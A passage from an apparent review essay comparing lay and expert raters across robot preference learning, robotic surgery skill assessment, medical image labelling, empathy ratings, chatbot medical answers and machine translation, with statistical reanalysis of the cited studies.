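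Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with simulated raters whose mistakes depended on what was in the clips. For instance, some raters erred mostly on pairs that looked alike. RIME's performance dropped considerably in some of these settings, and a method with no filter outperformed RIME in most settings.

One of their simulated raters comes close to the problem of joint strain, because its mistakes depended on the difference in motor torque between the two clips. These mistakes were not consistently easier or harder for RIME to handle than random ones. They were easier on one robot and harder on another once 30% or more of the labels were wrong. On a third robot they were harder at 10% but no harder above that. Unlike a real misconception, the simulation flips correct labels whichever clip has the higher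 torque, so its mistakes don't consistently favour one kind of motion. A layperson who takes vigorous movement for good movement would err in the same direction each time, which would probably be harder to filter out.

Even random labelling mistakes can do a lot of damage. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) reversed some of the labels for a simulated robot learning to press a button. A standard method succeeded only 16% of the time with 10% of labels wrong, and 2.3% with 15% wrong. The researchers then gave the robot a rough starting reward based on the distances from the hand to the button and from the button to its target position. This engineer's rule of thumb supplied part of what the raters would otherwise have had to teach, so the labels only had to correct it. Success rose to 98.8% and 46%, respectively.

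Cao and colleagues also tested this with five volunteers, who made 400 comparisons of a robot opening a window. The robot that started with a rough reward learned faster than one that didn't. But the interface displayed each clip's total reward above the video as a "soft reference". Volunteers could follow the number whenever they were unsure, and the researchers had asked them to avoid ties. The experiment is a fair test of the learning method, but it doesn't measure how well the volunteers would have judged from the video alone.

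### When people disagree with the programmed reward

A programmed reward can be wrong when human labellers are right. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled the clips for *Preference Transformer* themselves and knew the tasks well, but their labels often disagreed with scripted ones on every task they checked. In one pair of clips from the ant maze, they preferred the ant that was heading the right way. The script chose the other clip because it only adds up the reward collected within each segment and ignores direction. Both the people and the script were supposed to favour getting to the goal, so in this case the script was wrong.

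Similarly, Enduro's score is a good measure of a finished race but a poor guide to a clip of under two seconds in which no car passes another. Christiano and colleagues note that in games with infrequent rewards, two clips often both score zero, so their synthetic label is a tie. A person has more information, because they can see one car closing in on another. Infrequent rewards may also explain why scripted labels did so badly in Breakout, where a player scores only when the ball hits a brick, though Yuan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

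Programmed rewards can also misstate the goal. Cao and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5 to write a reward for a walking robot. GPT-5 chose the right quantities, which were speed, upright posture and height, but it simply added them together. Posture and height made up half the maximum, so a robot could earn half the reward by standing still at the right height. The reward also penalized walking faster than the target speed, which the task doesn't treat as a fault. Most lay raters would notice that a robot asked to walk was standing still.

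The raters seem to have been at fault in the 2017 Qbert experiment, since the same algorithm came much closer to the normal level of play when it used synthetic labels. Raters are also likely to misjudge energy use. If they prefer a lively gait that wastes power, they lack information that the programmed reward includes, and the simulator's record of motor torques would confirm the waste.

Most of these projects could not have found such cases in their main results because they scored the trained agents with the programmed reward. This method counts every disagreement with that reward against the labellers, even when the labellers were right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Kim and colleagues added a check in which the authors again served as the evaluators. They compared maze runs by differently trained agents without knowing which was which, and preferred the agents trained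 with the new reward model.

Some of the loss blamed on human labels may come from the formula that turns them into rewards. The usual formula gives every step of a segment equal weight. Kim and colleagues argue that people attend to critical moments and judge each step in light of earlier ones, so their model takes the preceding steps into account and learns how much weight to give each moment. With the same expert labels, agents trained on the usual kind of reward model scored 20.2 on the ant mazes, and agents trained on theirs scored 49.4. Agents trained on the task's own reward scored 58.8.

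### Laypeople and experts on the same task

Kim and colleagues did their own labelling because they thought control tasks, unlike language tasks, needed expert feedback. Training other people would have taken considerable effort, and they expected crowdsourced labels to be noisy. Other researchers have done the same. In *CLARIFY* (2025), for example, the authors compared 1.5-second clips themselves.

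Yuan and colleagues' results provide an indirect check on that decision, because both teams used the same four ant-maze datasets, the same training algorithm and similar transformer reward models. Agents trained on the crowd's labels scored 51.1 on average, compared with 49.4 for those trained on the experts' labels, but the crowd supplied 2,000 labels per maze and the experts 100 or 1,000. The two teams' agents also scored differently when trained on the task's own reward, so a gap of less than two points is not meaningful. Still, the result suggests that a large number of lay labels can make up for a lack of expertise when raters are judging whether an ant is getting closer to a goal.

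Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, compared the two groups more directly. They showed people two positions of an agent in a simulated set of four rooms and asked which was closer to the goal. The same system learned separately from four sources of labels:

| Source | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 66 | 445 |
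| Experts, mostly in computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One acquaintance of the authors with no technical background | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

Balsells and colleagues report that the system learned from non-experts without any loss of performance. The crowd excluded 12 of the original 78 workers, who had failed requirements that included control questions with known answers. The four sources also provided different numbers of labels, and two of them were single people. Still, expertise probably made little difference to judging which of two positions is closer to a target.

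The system was also designed to tolerate labelling mistakes, because it used the labels only to choose intermediate goals for the robot to explore. The robot then learned from its own movements, by treating each place it reached as if it had been trying to get there. A wrong label could send the robot to an unhelpful part of the room without teaching it that a bad movement was good.

The raters also didn't need to know what the robot could do. A position close to the goal is useless if the robot can't reach it, and a lay rater would have trouble judging that, so the software estimated it from the robot's past trips. An earlier version of the method lacked this step and often chose goals the agent couldn't reach, leaving it trapped. With the new version, a real wheeled robot learned to cross a living room from 453 labels by 40 crowd workers, and a real arm learned to push a bowl from 200 labels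 by 22 workers. Both also started with about ten demonstrations by a human operator.

Distance to a goal is much easier to judge than the quality of a movement. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded successful attempts by robots whose controllers turn camera images and written instructions into actions. Their written scale relied largely on visible events. A robot that went straight to the object and picked it up without hesitating got a high grade, and one that dropped it several times got a low one. Laypeople could probably count drops as well as engineers can. Pauses to replan also counted towards a low grade, and laypeople might find those harder to recognise.

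In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026), nine reviewers judged whether software had labelled recordings of two-armed robots fairly. The three with annotation experience accepted 86.3% of the points where the software divided the recordings and 77.7% of its descriptions of the action. The six without experience accepted 92.5% and 82.4%. Experienced reviewers may be stricter, but with groups this small, one or two people could easily account for the difference, and there was no reference label to show who was right. The type of label seems to have mattered more than experience. All three reviewers of an item accepted 77.3% of the labels for the robot's body but only 56.7% of those for its arms. Folding clothes was especially difficult to describe because both hands stay in contact with the cloth and make small adjustments that fit several descriptions.

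No study from 2025 or 2026 has turned up that compares how laypeople and roboticists rate the same videos of robot manipulation or humanoids. Nakajima surveyed 107 experienced roboticists as well as the public, but asked them which features of a demonstration video matter most. Robotics therefore has little direct evidence of how far lay raters fall short on the judgments where expertise should matter most, such as whether a grasp is secure or a motion is hard on the joints.

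## Laypeople and surgeons rating robotic surgery

Surgery allows a direct comparison between lay and expert raters, which robotics lacks. In a robot-assisted operation, a surgeon at a console steers instruments inside the patient while watching through a camera. Researchers can show the camera's recording to laypeople and surgeons and ask both groups to score it on the same scale. The raters are judging a person's skill with a machine, not an autonomous policy, but they face the same difficulties as people rating the can-moving arm. They can't see force directly and may not know what the operation requires.

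### What the scale asks

Most of these studies use the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS), which Goh, Goldfarb and colleagues introduced in *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills* (2012) after consulting expert surgeons. Raters score six domains from 1 to 5, guided by written descriptions of what earns a 1, 3 or 5. Crowd studies usually drop the sixth domain, autonomy, which concerns how much guidance the surgeon needed. The other five give a total between 5 and 25.

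| Domain | What a low score describes | What a video shows |
|---|---|---|
| Depth perception | Instruments overshoot their target | The overshoot itself |
| Bimanual dexterity | One hand does little, or the hands work against each other | Both instruments, when they are in view |
| Efficiency | Uncertain movements and little progress | The hesitation, but progress only to someone who knows the next step |
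| Force sensitivity | Rough handling, torn tissue, broken thread | The damage, but not the force |
| Robotic control | A poor camera view, colliding instruments | Most of it |

One study suggests that laypeople have the most trouble judging surgeons' use of force. In *Crowdsourcing Assessment of Surgeon Dissection of Renal Artery and Vein During Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues collected 14 ten-minute clips of surgeons exposing the kidney's blood vessels. The average scores from online workers correlated with those from surgeons at only 0.35 for force sensitivity, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the other four domains.

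That last figure is imprecise because there were so few clips. The 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.7 even if the clips were independent, and all of the clips came from only five surgeons. The surgeon raters may also have disagreed with each other about force, which would lower the correlation even if the crowd judged force well.

### Crowds that matched surgeons

The early studies recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill* (White, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015), the workers rated 49 surgeons on basic drills, which involved using a robot to move objects on a pegboard and to sew. *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) used recordings of 12 surgeons closing the bladders of live pigs. *Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues,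 2016) used 76 clips of 12 practising surgeons removing patients' prostates.

| Study | Task | Ratings per clip (crowd, surgeons) | Agreement between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Pegboard and suturing drills | 30, 3 | Alpha 0.84 and 0.92 |
| Holst and colleagues | Closing a pig's bladder | About 41, 7 | Correlation 0.95 |
| Powers and colleagues | Exposing kidney vessels | 39, at least 3 | Correlation 0.82 |
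| Ghani and colleagues | Parts of a prostate removal | About 39, about 5 | Correlation 0.78 |

Alpha here is Cronbach's alpha, which is usually higher than a correlation. If the two sets of averages are equally spread out, alphas of 0.84 and 0.92 correspond to correlations of about 0.72 and 0.85. The crowd therefore did no better on the drills than on the operations.

The crowds were also quick and cheap. Holst and colleagues collected all their crowd scores in under five hours, while the seven surgeons took 14 days. At 75 cents per rating, 50 workers cost $37.50 per video. Powers and colleagues cite an estimate of $75 to $126 for three surgeons to review a ten-minute video.

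But a high correlation only means that two groups ranked the videos similarly. In the pig study, the crowd's scores averaged 19.1 and the surgeons' 15.4. Surgeons gave their lowest-rated video 9.0, while the crowd gave it 15.5. Ghani and colleagues found that surgeons' scores for their peers ranged from 15.8 to 21.7, while the crowd's ranged from 19.2 to 20.9. A hospital that applied the surgeons' pass mark to crowd scores would pass people the surgeons would fail. This generosity would matter less for preference labels, because a reward model learns from which clip is better.

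These favourable results are typical. *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (Olsen, Genét and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 studies of many kinds of surgery. Most found moderate to very strong correlations between crowd and expert ratings, though in six the correlation was questionable or not significant. Three of the pig study's authors later became shareholders in C-SATS, a company that sells crowd assessments, although they had collected the data before the company existed.

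All these correlations use surgeons' scores as the reference. Patient outcomes are a more independent check. A conference abstract reported in UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017) found that crowd scores of 29 surgeons correlated with how often their patients needed a catheter replaced or were readmitted to hospital. This is encouraging, though patients' health and hospital care also affect these outcomes.

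### A patient panel that did not

Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*. They recruited 149 people, with a median age of 65, from a Danish panel of volunteer patients. The videos showed 15 surgeons performing three parts of a prostate removal on a simulator. Five were trainees who had assisted at the operation but never operated with a robot, five were experienced robotic surgeons who had never done this operation, and five did it regularly.

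Each volunteer scored ten of the 45 videos, giving 1,490 ratings, about 33 per video. Two surgeons, who had each done at least 110 of these operations, scored every video. Inter-rater reliability was 0.29 for the laypeople and 0.61 for the surgeons. The surgeons' scores separated the trainees from the most experienced group (p = 0.02). The laypeople's scores did so on only one of the three parts, the dissection of the nerves and vessels beside the prostate (p = 0.03).

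That one significant result may be luck. The researchers compared three pairs of groups on three parts of the operation. If no groups really differed and the nine comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result.

After each video, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robot-assisted surgery on them. They said yes 49% of the time for trainees and 52% of the time for each of the other groups. With roughly 500 answers per group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three percentage points.

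Healthcare experience didn't help volunteers match the surgeons' ratings. The average volunteer's scores were nearly six points away from the surgeons' average, and the 25 volunteers with healthcare training, mostly care workers and nurses, were slightly further off than the rest.

Olsen and colleagues applied a harder statistical test to the laypeople's scores than to the surgeons'. They combined the scores given by surgeons across the three parts of the operation but analysed those given by laypeople separately for each part. Combining the lay averages puts the most experienced group 1.4 points above the trainees. That gap is about 1.5 standard errors if the scores an operating surgeon received on the three parts are unrelated, and fewer if they are related, so it would still not be significant. But with only five operating surgeons per group, a gap had to be about twice the standard deviation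 between surgeons for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Laypeople may have seen a modest difference that this study was too small to detect.

### Reliable averages from unreliable raters

Olsen and colleagues don't say whether the reliability of 0.29 refers to one rater's score or to the average of everyone who scored the video, so it is unclear whether low reliability explains the failure.

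The study's other results show that the reliability of 0.29 must describe a single rater, not the average of 33 raters. Across the 45 videos, the lay averages have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If those averages had a reliability of only 0.29, 71% of their variance would be noise. Individual scores for the same video would then need a standard deviation of about 12 points, but the largest possible on a scale from 5 to 25 is about 10, with half the raters at each extreme.

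The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of 33 lay raters, each with a reliability of 0.29, has a reliability of 9.57 / 10.28, or about 0.93. Even if the surgeons' 0.61 is also a single-rater figure, the average of two surgeons has a reliability of only 0.76. Another 33 volunteers would therefore probably reproduce the lay ranking more closely than another two surgeons would reproduce the surgeons' ranking.

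A ranking this reliable can still fail to separate trainees from specialists, because the formula counts errors that raters share as signal. The study doesn't show what the volunteers were responding to.

The pig study supports this explanation. Holst and colleagues' published averages and standard deviations imply a single-rater reliability of a little over 0.2. Their online workers were individually no more consistent than the Danish patients, yet the workers' average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the surgeons'. The important difference between the two studies was therefore what the crowds' averages measured.

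Disagreement among surgeons also limits how closely a crowd's ratings can correlate with theirs. In Powers and colleagues' study, the surgeons' ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.38, despite training. If that is a single-rater figure, the average of three surgeons' ratings has a reliability of about 0.65. Even a crowd that knew each clip's true quality would then be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.80, the square root of 0.65. The actual crowd reached 0.82, so it could hardly have done better against those surgeons' ratings.

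### A commercial service

Crowd scoring has since become a commercial service. In *Evaluating the evaluators*, Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025) sent one provider, C-SATS, 70 videos of gallbladder removals and hernia repairs. The 48 surgeons who performed them ranged from senior trainees to practising surgeons. The paper describes the company's reviewers as trained medical personnel who aren't experts, so they knew more than a typical online worker.

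The reviewers gave trainees and practising surgeons almost identical scores, 20.21 and 20.25 for gallbladders and 20.45 and 20.46 for hernias. With both groups combined, scores rose with the number of operations a surgeon had done, with correlations of 0.65 for gallbladders and 0.54 for hernias. Most of this correlation came from the practising surgeons. Among trainees, whom a hospital would most want to assess, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.22, and neither was significant.

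C-SATS told the researchers that agreement among its reviewers was above 0.9 but would not disclose the data. That would be surprising for these videos, because the scores had a standard deviation of less than half a point, which leaves little real variation for reviewers to agree on.

Laverty and colleagues conclude that the service could not tell novices from experts. The scores fit that conclusion, but no surgeons rated the same videos, so we don't know whether surgeons would have done better. The participants also chose which operations to submit, so trainees may have sent their best.

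### Why the results conflict

Olsen and colleagues suggest that earlier crowds succeeded because they watched simple drills. This can't be the whole explanation, since crowds' ratings also matched surgeons' ratings for surgery on live pigs, kidneys and prostates.

GEARS may still measure skill poorly on complex tasks, even when some of the scores come from experts. In *Objective performance indicators versus GEARS*, Ershad Langroodi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained software to tell novices from surgeons with more than 500 robotic operations. On a difficult dissection task, the software was right 67% of the time using GEARS scores from experts and crowds, and 93% using measurements recorded by the robot. On a simpler suturing task, the two methods didn't differ significantly. The researchers work for Intuitive Surgical, which makes the robot and would benefit if hospitals relied on its measurements.

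There is better evidence that skill differences are easier to rate when they are large. Holst and colleagues acknowledge that their surgeons ranged from novices to faculty, which may have made the differences obvious. In a rough check using their published averages, the correlation between crowd and surgeon scores falls from 0.95 across all the videos to 0.80 among the eight that surgeons scored highest. Ershad Langroodi and colleagues found a similar pattern in one surgeon's successive operations. GEARS scores distinguished early cases from late ones with 87% accuracy when the two groups were far apart in time, but 76% when they were closer together. The robot's measurements were at least 90% accurate in both comparisons.

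Small differences in skill can't fully explain the Danish result, though. The trainees had never operated with a robot, the most experienced group did this operation routinely, and the two surgeon raters could tell these groups apart.

Clip length is a weaker explanation. Olsen and colleagues showed only the first five minutes of performances that lasted up to 43 minutes, but the pig videos averaged under five minutes and the crowd did well with them. The content of the clip may matter more, since the difficult part can come after the first five minutes. The surgeons who rated the clips saw the same openings, but they may have been better able to predict the rest of a performance from the surgeon's preparation.

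The studies also selected and trained their raters differently. Holst and colleagues asked workers to pick the more skilled of two surgeons doing a drill and to answer a question that checked whether they were paying attention. They discarded 113 of the 600 workers for failing either test. Olsen and colleagues gave volunteers a detailed explanation of the scale but no practice or test, while their surgeons discussed sample videos until they agreed. Olsen and colleagues argue that training the surgeons widened the gap between them and the volunteers. But Powers and colleagues also trained their surgeons, and rejected two out of five for failing a test video, and their crowd still matched the remaining surgeons.

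The studies also measured success differently. The early ones correlated average lay scores with average surgeon scores, whereas Olsen and colleagues mainly tested whether scores separated levels of experience. They don't report the correlation between lay and surgeon averages for each video, so their result can't be compared directly with the 0.95 from the pig study. The most likely explanation is that untrained crowds can rank surgeons when clumsiness is visible, but fail when the better surgeon's advantage lies in things laypeople haven't learned to notice. An experiment could test this by showing screened and unscreened laypeople the same videos, with both wide and narrow gaps in skill between surgeons.

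### Counting errors instead of scoring skill

Another way to reduce disagreement is to ask raters only whether specific steps and errors occurred. *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics* (Gómez Ruiz, Tou and colleagues, 2022) compared GEARS with a checklist of this kind for an operation that removes part of the rectum. The checklist divides the operation into 14 phases and 129 steps and lists 203 possible errors, more than half of them critical.

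After eight hours of training, two colorectal surgeons rated 20 unedited recordings using both the checklist and GEARS. They agreed on 94% of the checklist judgments but only 49% of the GEARS judgments. *Objective assessment of intraoperative skills for robot-assisted partial nephrectomy (RAPN)* reports a similarly low GEARS agreement of 0.44 for kidney operations.

The checklist still has a large advantage over GEARS after correcting these raw percentages for chance agreement, which is high when most errors don't occur. Novices made about 24 of the 203 possible errors, or 12%. Two raters who each ticked 12% of the boxes at random would agree on 79% of them. If the 94% applies to the error items alone, kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.71. If the raters spread their GEARS scores evenly over three of the five points, they would match 33% of the time by chance, and kappa would be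 about 0.24.

The evidence that it measures skill better is weaker. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues split the experienced surgeons into two groups by total errors, then reported that the low-error group made significantly fewer errors than the novices. Choosing surgeons for their low error counts makes that result much easier to get. If the two groups were about equal in size, the experienced surgeons as a whole averaged about 23 errors, almost the same as the novices. GEARS scores did differ significantly between all the experienced surgeons and the novices (p = 0.025). The low-error surgeons may have been more skilled, since experience doesn't guarantee skill, but confirming that would take an independent measure such as patient outcomes.

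A checklist reduces how much raters need to know, because the people who write it decide which events matter and the rater only has to recognise them. But both raters in this study were surgeons, so it doesn't show that laypeople could use the list. Recognising that someone is cutting in the wrong layer of tissue still requires knowing anatomy.

Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017) tested laypeople on a much smaller version of this task in *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*. The critical view is a safety check in keyhole gallbladder removal. Before cutting, the surgeon clears away enough tissue to be sure which duct and artery lead to the gallbladder. Crowd workers watched a tutorial on the criteria and then rated clips of up to a minute, each ending as the surgeon cut or clipped something. On the 40 videos that five experts also rated, the two groups'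 scores for the critical view correlated at 0.89. The study had no comparison group without the tutorial, so it can't show how much the tutorial helped.

Both groups also scored general technical skill and put the same 16 videos in the top category. Only two of those videos showed a satisfactory critical view. Raters who gave only an overall skill score could therefore have rewarded surgeons who cut before checking what they were cutting. A separate question about the critical view would have identified most of those surgeons.

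## Laypeople and specialists rating medical images and specialist text

Centaur Labs, a medical labelling company, offers its raters tutorials, as the critical-view study did, but it also tells them when they get an answer wrong and rewards those who do well. Three studies from 2024 used its platform, and in two of them the crowd matched or beat individual specialists. Laypeople have done worse when judging a whole conversation, medical answer or translation.

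### Lung scans with feedback

Congestion in the lungs can show up on an ultrasound scan as B-lines, bright streaks that run down from the lung's lining. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, asked users of a phone app to sort six-second clips into three types: no B-lines, one or more separate lines, or lines merged into a thick band. Anyone with a suitable phone could join and compete for cash prizes totaling $1,100.

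Six specialists labelled 393 clips, and their majority answer became the reference label. The researchers used 195 clips to teach the crowd and the other 198 to test it. The app showed the correct label after each answer on a teaching clip, but only thanked the user after an answer on a test clip. Users couldn't tell beforehand which kind of clip they had.

The app also tracked each user's accuracy on their last 50 teaching clips. An answer counted only if the user had already labelled at least 25 teaching clips and their accuracy was at least 80% at the time. Of the 99,238 answers from 426 people, 34,363 answers from 114 people counted.

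The crowd's majority answer matched the reference label on 87.9% of the test clips, compared with 85.0% for the average specialist (p = 0.15). This comparison favours the specialists, because each had a vote in the reference label. When the researchers compared each specialist with the majority of the other five, the specialists averaged 80.8% and the crowd 87.4%.

| Type of clip | Test clips | Crowd | Average specialist |
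|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Much of the crowd's high overall score comes from clips of normal lungs. Answering "no B-lines" every time would score 70%. When the three types of clip count equally, the crowd scores 76.1% and the average specialist 78.2%, but the crowd leads again (76.9% to 71.2%) when each specialist's own vote is left out of the reference used to score them. The crowd mislabelled half of the clips with separate B-lines. There were too few of these clips to show that specialists label them better (p = 0.09), but a hospital would want to know whether they do before relying on a crowd to find subtle signs of disease.

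The same six specialists labelled the teaching clips and the test clips, so if they shared a mistake, users would have learned it in training and been scored as correct for repeating it. The crowd could also pass on its own mistakes, because once enough of the better users agreed about an unlabelled clip, the app started using their answer to teach others.

### Skin lesions and weighted votes

Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024) had a more independent reference for their study of skin lesions, *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, because laboratory examination of tissue had established which lesions were malignant. App users had 20 seconds to sort each image into one of seven types. Three-quarters of the images were training images with feedback, and the rest came from a test set of 1,511.

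The average participant was right on 42.7% of test images, where guessing would give about 14%. But when the researchers took the most common answer among the 21 to 25 people who had labelled each image, accuracy rose to 78.2%. In an earlier study, the average dermatologist scored 74.7%. Eight answers per image were enough to match the dermatologists' average. The prizes came to about 1.2 cents per answer.

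The researchers also weighted each vote by the voter's accuracy on the training images. Suppose two people with accuracies of 80% and 70% call a lesion a melanoma, and three people with accuracies of 40% each call it a mole. A simple vote gives "mole" by three to two, while the weighted vote gives "melanoma" by 1.5 to 1.2. Weighting raised accuracy to 79.6%, which meant about 21 more images were classified correctly. Counting only the seven best voters on each image did slightly better, at 80.3%. Using only the single best voter gave 78.0% and did badly on rare lesions. When all seven lesion types counted equally, the best voter scored 69.0%, compared with 78.2% for a simple vote of the whole crowd.

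The simple vote was still wrong on more than a fifth of the images, because people often made the same mistakes. Participants mistook moles for melanomas 13.8% of the time, but for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition, only 3.9%. Sometimes the image doesn't contain enough information to identify the lesion, and counting the votes differently can't fix that.

### Outlining the bowel

In *Real-time near infrared artificial intelligence using scalable non-expert crowdsourcing in colorectal surgery*, Skinner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers outline the bowel and the abdominal wall in frames from videos of operations, a task that many researchers had thought needed surgical knowledge. The workers first completed 13 training steps and had to pass a test against ten expert outlines, and the platform kept testing them as they worked. At least five people outlined each frame. Software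 counted a pixel as bowel if at least four of them had included it, and as abdominal wall if at least two had.

On 510 test frames, the crowd's outlines had an average F1 score of 0.86 for bowel and 0.79 for abdominal wall when compared with an expert's. F1 is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so two outlines of equal size with a score of 0.86 share 86% of their area. A model trained on the crowd's labels for another 27,000 frames did about as well, at 0.89 and 0.78. Experts needed two minutes per frame, so labeling that training set would have taken them about 900 hours. Only one expert outlined each test frame, so we can't tell whether 0.79 is a mediocre score or close to the best anyone could achieve.

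### Judging empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, 2025) compared ratings of 200 written conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a crowd and several language models answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions, from four rating schemes. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones.

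Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its figures for the separate questions have a median of 0.33.) The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 against that median rating. This doesn't show that the model was more consistent than the experts, because it had worked examples in its instructions and it's easier to agree with the median of three experts than with any one of them.

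The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". Experts called this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but three others took it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

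The experts may not be the right reference, though. For one rating scheme, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of its nine questions, the crowd agreed with these support seekers more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may have been generous out of politeness. Still, a developer who wants users to feel understood should give more weight to users' ratings, while one who is training counsellors has better reason to follow the experts.

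### Medical answers that all seem trustworthy

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots answer 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Who rated, and what | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
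| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The paper describes the lay ratings as uniformly favourable with little separation between the chatbots. That is true of trustworthiness, but laypeople saw a clear difference in whether an answer gave steps they could take, and their ranking on that question matched the physicians' ranking for accuracy. The physicians barely separated the chatbots on logical consistency. Some of the contrast therefore comes from asking the two groups different questions. Laypeople were asked whether the answers sounded reliable and believable, not whether they were medically correct.

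The sample was also very small. The laypeople were mostly young Europeans, half of them undergraduates, and most of the physicians were still in training. Each group's average ratings had a reliability of about 0.5, which implies, by the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single layperson. The experimenters also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its score for completeness.

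### Crowds and professional translators

Machine translation researchers had a similar argument some years earlier. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, that a machine had equalled human translators. It cited a study of 11 languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations more generously than professional translators did and corrected very little in them. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) repeats that study's explanation that people who don't know translation may not notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable than another.

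According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowd workers gave about two-thirds of the judgments in the 2019 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Only 46% of the crowd judgments came from workers who had passed quality control.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested how much the choice of rater mattered. Crowd workers and professional translators used the same 0-to-6 scale to score two human and eight machine translations of the same Chinese news texts into English. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found in each segment, up to five. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse.

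| Translation | Crowd score (rank) | Professional score (rank) | Error points (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations highest. The crowd preferred a machine translation to both and ranked one of the human translations seventh out of ten. The crowd's ranking is noisier because the crowd gave one score per segment and the professionals gave three. The crowd did better on translations from English into German, ranking two of the three human translations highest.

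Some automatic quality measures agreed with the professionals' error marks better than the crowd did. Later in 2021, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* used the same error-marking method for its main results, with nine professional translators. Its secondary tests used cheaper single scores, also from professionals.

### Texts that divide specialists too

Expertise made little difference to agreement between raters in Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024), *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*. Participants searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for evidence supporting or refuting ten medical claims from Twitter. Average kappa was 0.24 among nine master's students in computational linguistics and 0.22 among ten people with a biomedical background. The two groups' majority verdicts matched on eight claims. On the other two, the experts found support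 where the students found no evidence either way.

This doesn't show that the students were as accurate as the experts, because the study had no independent record of which verdicts were right. Ten claims are also too few to rule out a modest difference. The students may also have agreed with each other for worse reasons. When two students both judged a claim supported, they cited a paper in common 48% of the time, compared with 33% for experts. Wührl and colleagues think the experts chose their evidence more carefully instead of accepting the first paper that seemed to fit. The students could also use PubMed to look up what they didn't know, and the researchers supplied the first search terms.

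Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked at easy and hard texts separately. They took labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about fiscal policy. The three authors, all PhD students trained in political science, labelled 100 texts per study. They then gave 165 crowd workers 20 texts each, half from those on which 13 language models agreed most and half from those on which the models agreed least.

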